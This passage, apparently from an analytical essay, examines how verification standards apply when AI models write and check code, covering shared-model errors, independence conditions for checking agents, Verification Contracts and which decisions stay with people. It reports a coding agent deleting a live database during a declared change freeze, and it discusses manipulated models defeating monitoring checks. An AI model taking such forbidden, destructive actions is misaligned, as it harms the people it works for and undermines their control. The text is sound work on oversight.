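Whether the two companies satisfy the standard also depends on which text applies. They satisfy NASA's definition, which refers only to people, but under the guidance in the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, the checkers should have their own test and analysis tools. A model that reviews code or writes tests is surely such a tool, and has little in common with a shared compiler. On this reading, the checking company should use a different model, or at least test the shared one for errors that could hide faults in the software.

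Ghanem's argument is harder to answer once the checking company has switched models. The company then meets the 2004 guidance in full, because it has its own staff, management, budget and tools. But the two models may have learned from much the same code, and an inspector who checks each condition will find nothing wrong. Someone has to run the checker on the generator's own mistakes to find out whether it misses them.

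Such a test would fit in the existing guidance, which already requires checkers to show that a shared tool doesn't mask errors. A future edition could extend this requirement to any two AI models used on a project, one for development and the other for checking, and could use the coincident-failure ratio as the measure. Choosing a limit would be hard because nobody has yet measured enough pairs of generators and checkers to know what ratio is normal.

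### How far do the existing rules help?

Ghanem largely accepts the reply that deterministic tools and proofs restore independence. An analyser that tracks how a program uses memory doesn't share a language model's tendencies. The paper's example of a proof is the one for seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that it meets its specification. Nobody has to trust the developers' intuition about the code, although the proof relies on the specification and on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code.

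These tools also suit the existing standards, because a team can state exactly which faults an analyser must find and test whether it finds them. But they can't check a rule that nobody has written down, so as they do more of the checking, a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the specification.

A stronger objection is that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 already require projects to assess how a tool might fail and what would catch the failure. A careful assessor who learned that one model had written both the code and the tests would surely object, and using a different kind of tool, as IEC 61508 suggests, would be a sensible remedy.

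But this works only if the assessor thinks of the problem. A vendor can prove that its reviewer finds 95% of the faults in a standard collection without showing how many of this generator's errors it finds. The assessor also may not know that two products run on the same model, because vendors can change the model behind a product without changing its name.

Ghanem also considers the objection that people share an education and make the same mistakes too. Ghanem replies that a human reviewer needs to be independent only of the model that wrote the code, not of other people. People and models learn in different ways, so their errors should overlap less. Ghanem's direct evidence for this is thin. Altered images that reliably fool neural networks mislead people only when they have very little time to look, and even then much less often, but recognising pictures is a different task from reading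 code.

A reviewer who starts out independent can lose that independence. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Research on automation has found that both experts and beginners stop checking a system that is usually right.

Ghanem concludes from this that reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the model's, and should sometimes receive planted faults so that they stay alert. They should also do some work without AI to keep up their skills. Separate management still matters for reviewers, because the classical conditions were designed for people. On a project that follows these rules, DO-178C's "other person" has real work to do.

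### Independence for AI agents

Sion and April's conditions for agents separate the checker from the generator's context, control and incentives. Their working rules include never counting the generator's own tests as sufficient evidence. The checker also reports faults but doesn't repair them, because a checker that repairs code becomes a second generator with the same incentive to pass the code.

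These conditions exclude common practice. Before the Claude Code team's agent proposes a change, a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. If the first agent starts that review and decides what to do with the result, the reviewer lacks managerial independence, even with a fresh context. The reviews that run after the change is proposed come closer to managerial independence, provided the first agent can't switch them off or change their instructions.

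Sion and April replace financial independence with independence of incentive, but someone still decides how many tokens a checker may use, just as someone decides how many hours a human tester may spend. In their experiment, the two-phase checker used about 126,000 tokens per run. If the development manager pays for those tokens, the manager can save money on a late project by cutting the second phase, and the report may still show that an independent checker approved the code. A full adaptation would therefore keep the requirement for financial independence and add one for independence of incentive.

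Their main proposal is a Verification Contract, which lists what the team must demonstrate before release. A person approves it before any code exists, so the generator can't influence it. Their example is a service in which users may read only their own documents. The contract turns this into claims that a test could refute:

- Nobody receives a document without logging in.
- One user can't obtain another's documents by any route, including search and export.
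- The service rejects an expired login.
- Nobody can retrieve a deleted document.

As evidence, it also requires the checker to test sequences of requests, try random document numbers, and catch every fault planted in the permission checks. It leaves the service's owner to decide whether an administrator may read everything.

A person can review such a contract without reading the code, and its length depends on the number of requirements and risks, not on how much code the agent writes. The refund function's contract might include the line "a claim on day 30 after the order succeeds". A shop owner would have a fair chance of noticing the wrong word there, and a much smaller chance in a thousand lines of code. But an agent may draft the contract, and an owner who skims it could approve the misreading.

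After the checks, the person deciding on the release receives a report stating, for each requirement, whether the checker verified it, found a violation, or could not test it, and what evidence supports that result. Sion and April give no overall score, because nobody has established how to combine a proof, a mutation score and a thousand random tests into one number.

The experiment with the 46 planted faults doesn't test this part of the proposal, because the checkers worked directly from the specification and nobody wrote or approved a contract. The results give some support to using a separate checker, but they don't show whether people would find more errors by reading contracts than by reading code.

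### Which decisions stay with people?

Ghanem leaves three jobs to people even when machines do most of the checking. People decide what the specification should require, are accountable for the result, and keep the power to stop the system. They don't have to approve every change to do these jobs.

The argument about the specification is the most general, since only the shop's owner can decide when the refund period should start. The argument about responsibility depends on the law, as Ghanem acknowledges. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI systems and know the danger of trusting automated output too much. A coding agent isn't automatically a high-risk system under that law, but a company that ships faulty software remains responsible for it.

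The power to stop the system matters most if an attacker has manipulated a model that several of the checks rely on, because those checks may then all report no problems. In Ghanem's view, an independent, deterministic program can stop the system, but a person should decide when it acts and be accountable for that decision.

Under Ghanem's criteria, how much freedom an agent should have depends on how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, how quickly the agent has to act, whether a reliable check exists, and whether an attacker might interfere. The older standards, by contrast, set their levels mainly by the severity of a failure. Ghanem's criteria might allow an agent to work alone on a serious problem if a dependable tool can check the result.

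The 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, comes close to this. Its rules allowed no human help, and the competing systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities the organisers had planted.

Ghanem describes a 2025 accident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database during a declared freeze on changes. Reversibility was decisive, because the company could recover the data from a stored copy. Afterwards the vendor separated test data from live data, made changes easier to undo, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These measures would have limited the damage even if every reviewer, human or machine, had approved the agent's work.
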